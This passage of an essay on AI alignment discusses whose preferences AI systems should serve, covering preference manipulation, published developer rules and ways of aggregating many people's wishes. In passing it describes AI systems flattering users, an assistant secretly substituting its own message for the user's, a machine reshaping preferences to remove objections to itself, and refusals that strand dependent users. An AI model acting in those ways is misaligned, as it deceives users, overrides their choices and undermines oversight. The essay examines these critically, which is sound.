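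Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI designers have to face this choice because their systems inevitably help to form people's preferences. They divide preferences into layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and a person's sense of who she is to her most general values. In their model, the state of the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs all change together, and each new state depends partly on what the system does and how it presents the options. Designers should then try to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to five constraints:

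- Inner coherence: the system should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: the system should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

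Reflective endorsement gives little protection by itself, because an app that has thoroughly changed Noor's tastes will get her approval in June. Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases. It compares her preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as never using the app. If Δ₁ is the gap after one month, Δ₂ the gap after two, and so on, the rule is

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ* ≤ *B*

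where *B* is the most influence the designers will allow. Suppose that without the app Noor would have gone on rating videos at 4, but that with it she rates them at 5, then 6, then 7. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so a limit of 5 would rule the app out.

The same rule would also forbid a teacher from getting an indifferent child to love books, unless the baseline were another teacher. Kanwal and Tran recognize this and suggest that an educational system might use a human tutor as its baseline. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Designers therefore must decide which changes are good before they can choose a baseline, and they can't use the formula to decide this. The framework also lacks a method for measuring preferences or for choosing the size of *B*. It makes the problem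 precise, but nobody has yet shown that a system built on it would leave people better off.

Avoiding the choice doesn't seem possible either. Kanwal and Tran discuss earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who showed that common training methods already favor different moments. Systems that learn by imitating people favor people's initial preferences, systems trained on ratings favor later ones, and feeds favor immediate engagement. Carroll's team also considered a cautious rule that permits an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule may permit very little besides doing nothing.

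### What developers have written down

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery when the company released the April 2025 update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals were so different from the ones it wanted. A written rule does little for users if training rewards something else. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release.

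The 2025 editions of the Model Spec also cover cases like Leila's. If a user seems to be acting against her own broader goals, the assistant should briefly say so and then respect her decision, unless a safety rule prevents this. In Gabriel's terms, this comes close to serving informed preferences, because the assistant appeals to something the user already wants.

Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company goes further towards the user's interests there, asking Claude to give weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes. But it also tells Claude to respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and to lean towards her autonomy when she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself. Anthropic accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection, which is again a test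 of informed preference.

Both companies would probably want the assistant to respond to Leila in much the same way, by cautioning her and then giving her the message if she still wants it. They differ more over how far an assistant should look beyond the goals she has mentioned. Anthropic's wording gives the assistant more reason to notice that she has started asking it for advice every night and has stopped calling her friends, but also more opportunity to misjudge what is good for her.

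### Advice, refusal and secret substitution

Leila could object that she asked for a message, not an opinion about her family. She is an adult who has known her sister all her life, and the people who trained the assistant have never met either of them. Mill's argument about general presumptions is especially strong here because a company may be making them for hundreds of millions of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can’t capture every preference". A company with mistaken ideas about family life could do much more damage than an official with the same ideas. Its judgment of what is good for users may also favor what is good for its revenue.

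The usual reply is that advice and refusal are not coercion. A law against carrying bricks would have taken away Jayamma's living, whereas Leila can write her message herself in two minutes if an assistant declines to do it. Advice interferes even less, since she can ignore it. If the assistant asks whether she wants to wait until morning when she has already thought it over for a year, she loses only a few seconds.

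This reply is convincing for Leila's message, but refusal does more harm when people have no good alternative. Someone who can't write well, or who depends on an assistant for all her correspondence, loses much more when it refuses, and she may have nowhere else to go if every company adopts the same rule. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) hold in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that people's relationships with assistants should preserve users' autonomy and not rest on unwarranted material dependence. As users become more dependent, a company is less able to defend a refusal by saying that they can go elsewhere.

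The reply doesn't cover an assistant that writes a gentler message and presents it as the one Leila asked for. This leaves her with less control than an open refusal would, because she doesn't know there is anything to object to. If the assistant also sends the message for her, she may never find out what her sister read. Ron's doctor would do something similar if he gave Ron drug A and told him it was drug B. Drug A would be better for Ron's pneumonia, but the doctor would be taking the decision away from him without his knowing.

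## Whose values an AI system should serve when people disagree

Leila's message will affect her sister, but the assistant that writes it has only one user. Other AI systems act for many people whose wishes conflict. Suppose one manages an apartment building's courtyard, and Omar asks to hold his daughter's wedding there. He would gain 30 units of welfare from the wedding. Each of his twenty neighbors would lose 1 unit because of the noise. The neighbors also dislike his family, and each would lose another unit just from seeing the family enjoy themselves.

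### Adding up everyone's preferences

The simplest proposal is for the system to add up everyone's preferences and choose the option with the highest total. The total for the wedding is 30 − 20 − 20 = −10, so the system turns Omar down. Without the neighbors' ill will, the total would have been 10 and the system would have approved the wedding.

Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument for adding in 1955, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how AI researchers have used it. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the system's, obey the standard axioms for consistent choice under risk. It also assumes that if everyone prefers one option to another, the system does too. The system must then rank each option *x* by

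*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

where *U*₁ is the first person's utility function, *U*₂ the second person's, and so on. The weights *w* are fixed, but the theorem doesn't determine how large they should be. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by imagining someone who has to choose without knowing which of these people he will be.

The theorem also requires people to have the same beliefs about the future. If they don't, the weights have to shift towards the people whose predictions turn out to be correct, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). Everyone would accept this arrangement in advance, because everyone expects to be right.

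The argument does not exclude malicious preferences, because its axioms require only that each person's preferences be consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare. The requests and ratings that AI systems learn from are not limited to such preferences, so somebody would have to separate the neighbors' wish for sleep from their wish to spoil a wedding.

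### Setting malice to zero

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, wants machines to have no objective except to satisfy human preferences. They should start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behavior. He describes a person's concern for others with a coefficient of altruism, the weight that she places on their welfare. For one of Omar's neighbors, this means

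neighbor's utility = her own welfare + *c* × Omar's welfare

If *c* is positive, she is glad when Omar does well. In the example, *c* is −1/30, because she loses 1 unit when he gains 30. In his slides, Russell follows Harsanyi's exclusion of malice and recommends that machines "zero out" such negative preferences, including sadism, pride and envy. Setting *c* to zero for all twenty neighbors raises the wedding's total to 10, so the system approves it.

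This rule has the same problem as any other that removes only the negative terms, because it also ignores the woman who wants her brother's attacker punished. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals and people's desire to have more than others among the open problems.

In Russell's design, the machine itself would have to identify malice, because it learns what people want by watching them. The courtyard system might receive twenty noise complaints, none of which mention Omar's family. It could check whether the same neighbors had complained about equally loud parties given by other people, which is better evidence than a council analyst usually has. But it would need detailed records of how everyone in the building behaves, and it could still mistake a light sleeper's complaint for bigotry. *What is malevolence?*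 warns that malevolent people can be hard to recognize, that malevolence is a matter of degree, and that malevolent people can have moral convictions.

People may also change their behavior because they know the machine is learning from it. In an example from Russell's slides, a woman can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A staple is worth 51 cents to her and a paperclip 49 cents, so if she were alone, she would make two staples. If she does that while the robot is watching, it will make ninety more staples, and she will have 92 × $0.51 = $46.92 worth. If she makes one of each, the robot will make fifty of each, and she will have $51 worth.

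The woman gains by choosing something other than her favorite, because her choice teaches the robot that she values both kinds almost equally. Such teaching is useful when a machine serves one person, but when twenty neighbors share a machine, a spiteful neighbor who knows that it ignores spite can mislead it, for example by complaining about everybody's parties for a month before she objects to Omar's.

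Some people would harm others without malice. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes Russell on a deeply held religious belief that requires killing someone. A rule against negative coefficients would not stop the believer, who might sincerely wish his victim well. Russell relies instead on the victim's right to life, which he thinks outweighs the belief every time.

A machine could also make people less malicious instead of ignoring their malice. Russell admits that raising people's altruism and reducing their sadism, pride and envy is tempting, but he urges extreme caution about deliberately engineering preferences on a global scale. A machine might do some good by removing the neighbors' dislike of Omar's family, but it could use the same methods to remove their objections to the machine itself.

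### What everyone would want on reflection

Russell wants machines to follow the current preferences of living people, not a single idealized set. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had proposed something closer to informed preferences for the whole human species. He thought a superintelligent AI system should first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should then act on those wishes where they agree.

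Yudkowsky's method filters out malice that people would disown. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that if Fred's hatred faded, his decision would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

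The system then compares the predicted wishes of everyone alive, but it doesn't simply take a vote. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He already doubted these rules when he published them, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

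Fred's case is easy because Fred is ashamed of his hatred. Omar's neighbors might be proud of theirs and keep it after any amount of reflection. If so, only opposition from other people would keep the system from acting on it. Yudkowsky replies to pessimists that the standard they use to condemn cruel people must come from human minds, so a system that studies human minds can find it there. That is true, but it doesn't show that this standard would prevail in most people once the system had extrapolated their wishes.

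Yudkowsky particularly wanted to prevent programmers from imposing their own values. He imagined members of al-Qaeda building the first such system and asked what advice they would accept from an atheist. Neither side would agree to use the other's values. But both might agree to consult all of humanity and ask what people would want if they knew more, because each side expects that knowledge to favor its own view. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he again says the builders should not directly impress their personal values on the system.

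The builders would still have to define what it means to know more or to grow up further together, and different definitions could lead to different results. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He considered appointing a Last Judge, who would review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but he saw that this person might mistake moral progress for a disaster. For example, even most opponents of slavery in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

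The objections to an ideal adviser apply even more strongly here, because the system has to predict how billions of people would change and influence one another. Yudkowsky himself thought that a helpful person should not act on a friend's supposed deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering. He hoped that a machine could do better, and that it would stop safely if it could not, but nobody has yet built one that could try.

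### Votes among raters

Developers already combine many people's judgments, without predicting what anyone would think on reflection, when they train a model on ratings from different raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a recent proof that this training is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each rater ranks the possible answers, and an answer gets one point for every answer ranked below it.

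Suppose that 100 raters rank three answers to a question about whether a city should control rents:

| Answer | 55 raters | 45 raters | Points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Argues for rent control | First | Third | 110 |
| Sets out both sides | Second | First | 145 |
| Refuses to discuss it | Third | Second | 45 |

The balanced answer wins. But if the developers had not offered the refusal, which nobody ranked first, the answer in favor of rent control would have won by 55 to 45. Developers can therefore influence the result by choosing which answers raters see, even if they count every rating honestly.

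Social choice theory is the study of ways to turn many people's preferences into one decision. According to a survey from June 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, researchers have used it to identify conditions under which methods of training AI systems provably violate properties that a fair voting rule should have. The balanced answer in the table may well still be the better choice, since 45 people put the partisan one last. But developers who have never thought of their training method as a voting rule haven't asked whether it is a good one. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues urge developers to decide deliberately which people should give feedback, what kind they should give and how to combine it.

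A better way of counting ratings will not remove a prejudice that most raters share. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters see nothing wrong with a joke about a minority, while the other 20, mostly members of that minority, find it degrading. Under simple majority rule, the model will learn that the joke is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing more raters from the people an answer could hurt, partly because those people often know more about the harm. They also consider giving some people a veto, so that copyright holders, for example, could block a model that reproduced their stories even if most users would enjoy it.

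They also mention a stronger rule, which gives all the weight to the person who objects most. This would keep the joke out, but it would also let a hostile neighbor prevent Omar's wedding if he felt strongly enough. A rule that protects people according to how strongly they object needs a separate way to decide which objections deserve protection.

### A trial with a thousand people

A company can also use public input to revise the written rules for its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a trial with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests whose best answer might be a matter of opinion. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. The researchers generated three to represent different opinions, and GPT-4o supplied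 the fourth.

The researchers then asked another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers by applying the company's Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on principles such as expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

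The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the model applying its rules had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. It may therefore have agreed with the participants partly because it had learned what people like. An average can also hide a minority with very different views. If 900 people agreed with the rules 84 per cent of the time and the other 100 agreed only 44 per cent of the time, the average would still be 80 per cent.

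OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the participants' rankings, suggested new wording and tested whether it increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But no researcher could read millions of people's responses this closely.

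The company's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would enable political persuasion aimed at particular groups on a huge scale. This was sensible, because someone who ranks four answers to one request has no reason to think about what happens when millions of people make the same request. But because the reviewers had the final say, the participants only advised the company. The researchers didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

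The trial also avoided the hardest cases, since OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. The participants worked alone, so they never heard the reasons of people who had ranked the answers differently. Sagoff would have called this a survey of consumers rather than citizens. In earlier work on collective constitutional AI, published in 2024, Huang and colleagues gathered principles from the public instead of inferring them from rankings, but somebody still has to decide what to do when those principles conflict.

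### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, rather than aim to satisfy preferences as such, whether individual or combined. The people the system affects should negotiate those standards. The residents might agree that anyone can book the courtyard, that requests are considered in the order they arrive, and that music stops at eleven. The system would then approve Omar's wedding without estimating how much anybody dislikes him.

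They argue that training on ratings already works partly this way. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like to receive. A rating is then evidence about a standard for assistants, much as a diving judge's score is evidence about the quality of a dive. The rater can be wrong about the standard even if she reports her own opinion accurately.

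On their account, a good assistant helps its user but also respects other people. It might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger, and it might refuse to harm someone directly. These standards mostly apply to conduct rather than motives. If one of Omar's neighbors wants to write a letter about the noise, the assistant can help him write a truthful one whether he is tired or spiteful. If he asks it to invent a complaint to the police, it can refuse in either case.

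This approach also requires much less information than adding up preferences. People who can't agree on how much a wedding is worth compared with a night's sleep may still agree on a time for the music to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that one system could not feasibly calculate what would best satisfy all of humanity, and that no developer able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. They fear that if a developer did try, the result would be a "tyranny of creator values".

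But their agreement may be unfair. The twenty neighbors could outvote Omar and ban weddings, knowing that only his family wants to hold one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a stricter condition from Scanlon's moral philosophy, under which the system's standards must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Omar could reasonably reject a ban aimed at him. But someone still has to judge what is reasonable, and the neighbors will probably think they are being reasonable.

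One proposal for cases where people fail to agree at all is to use standards that everyone would accept in a hypothetical negotiation. This brings back some of the difficulty with extrapolated volition, since the designers have to predict what other people would accept. Those who propose this also point out that disagreement does little damage when a system hardly affects anyone except its user, because people can then use different systems. Disagreement is more dangerous when one person's system can seriously harm others, but they hope that people will then at least agree on minimum safety standards, as rival countries sometimes do about dangerous weapons.

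### Where developers draw the line

Developers already publish standards for the role of a general assistant. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that the 2025 rules allow OpenAI's models to discuss any topic as long as the discussion doesn't facilitate harm. Anthropic's rule about leaning towards a user's autonomy covers only legal activities that endanger nobody else. Both companies therefore treat harm to others as a reason to limit how far their models satisfy a user's preferences.

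A rule against facilitating harm applies mainly to what an answer would help someone do, though malice can still be evidence of what the person will do with it. If a man asks when his neighbor usually leaves for work, his reason for asking affects how dangerous the answer is. The assistant needs to estimate what he is likely to do with the answer. It can do that without a theory of which desires are evil, and even if he believes he is acting for the neighbor's good.

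Political questions are harder because people disagree about what counts as harm. The Model Spec says that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda" and that OpenAI's models should generally fulfill requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion, although it acknowledges that people could interpret this in many ways. For example, requests for a speech against immigration, a speech in favor of it, and ten thousand messages that each exploit a particular voter's fears all come from somewhere on that spectrum. A company can treat the two speeches equally and refuse to write the messages for either side, but someone who thinks the speech against immigration is harmful will not regard this as neutral.

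### Whether the filter is a political preference

Critics can therefore object that a company's filter is itself a political preference, which it imposes on people who never voted for it. The other methods also require someone to choose a filter:

| Method | What it takes in | What it filters out | Who chooses the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding preferences, with malice set to zero | Preferences inferred from behavior | Wishes that other people do badly | The designers who define malice |
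| Extrapolated volition | What everyone would want on reflection | Wishes that people would disown or that others strongly oppose | The programmers of the first version |
| Voting among raters | Rankings of answers | Answers that lose the vote | Whoever picks the raters, the answers and the voting rule |
| OpenAI's trial | Rankings and reasons from about 1,000 people | Proposals that the reviewers reject | OpenAI |
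| Norms for a role | Judgments about how such a system should behave | Conduct that breaks the norms | The people affected, if they can agree |

A company can reply that it has no neutral option. Without rules about politics, its raters' habits and its training data would decide how its models answered. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that removing the rules would remove the politics, but it doesn't explain why the company should be the one to choose. Elections also need someone to design the ballot, but voters can remove the government responsible for it.

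OpenAI's other reply is that it publishes its rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that this gives more people something concrete to examine, question and improve. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, OpenAI has also effectively placed the text in the public domain so that other developers can adapt it. Publication helps critics show that a rule is biased or that a model doesn't follow it, but it gives them no power to change the rule, and the public trial gave participants very little power to do so.

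Filters also differ in how political they are. A rule against helping someone poison his neighbor is a moral judgment, but people of almost every party accept it. A rule about which claims on immigration count as hateful would be much more divisive, so the objection is much stronger against it. A company can weaken the objection by keeping its filter close to the harms that nearly everyone recognizes. However, the filter will then miss some prejudice that most people do not yet recognize, just as most Americans in 1800 saw nothing wrong with a ban on interracial marriage.

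A company could also offer several filters. OpenAI says future work could define multiple defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. Users could then choose one. This would answer much of the objection for questions like whether an assistant should swear or how bluntly it should criticize a conspiracy theory. It works less well when the answer affects other people. Omar and his neighbors can each have an assistant that reflects their values, but the system that manages their shared courtyard can't follow all of their rules at once.
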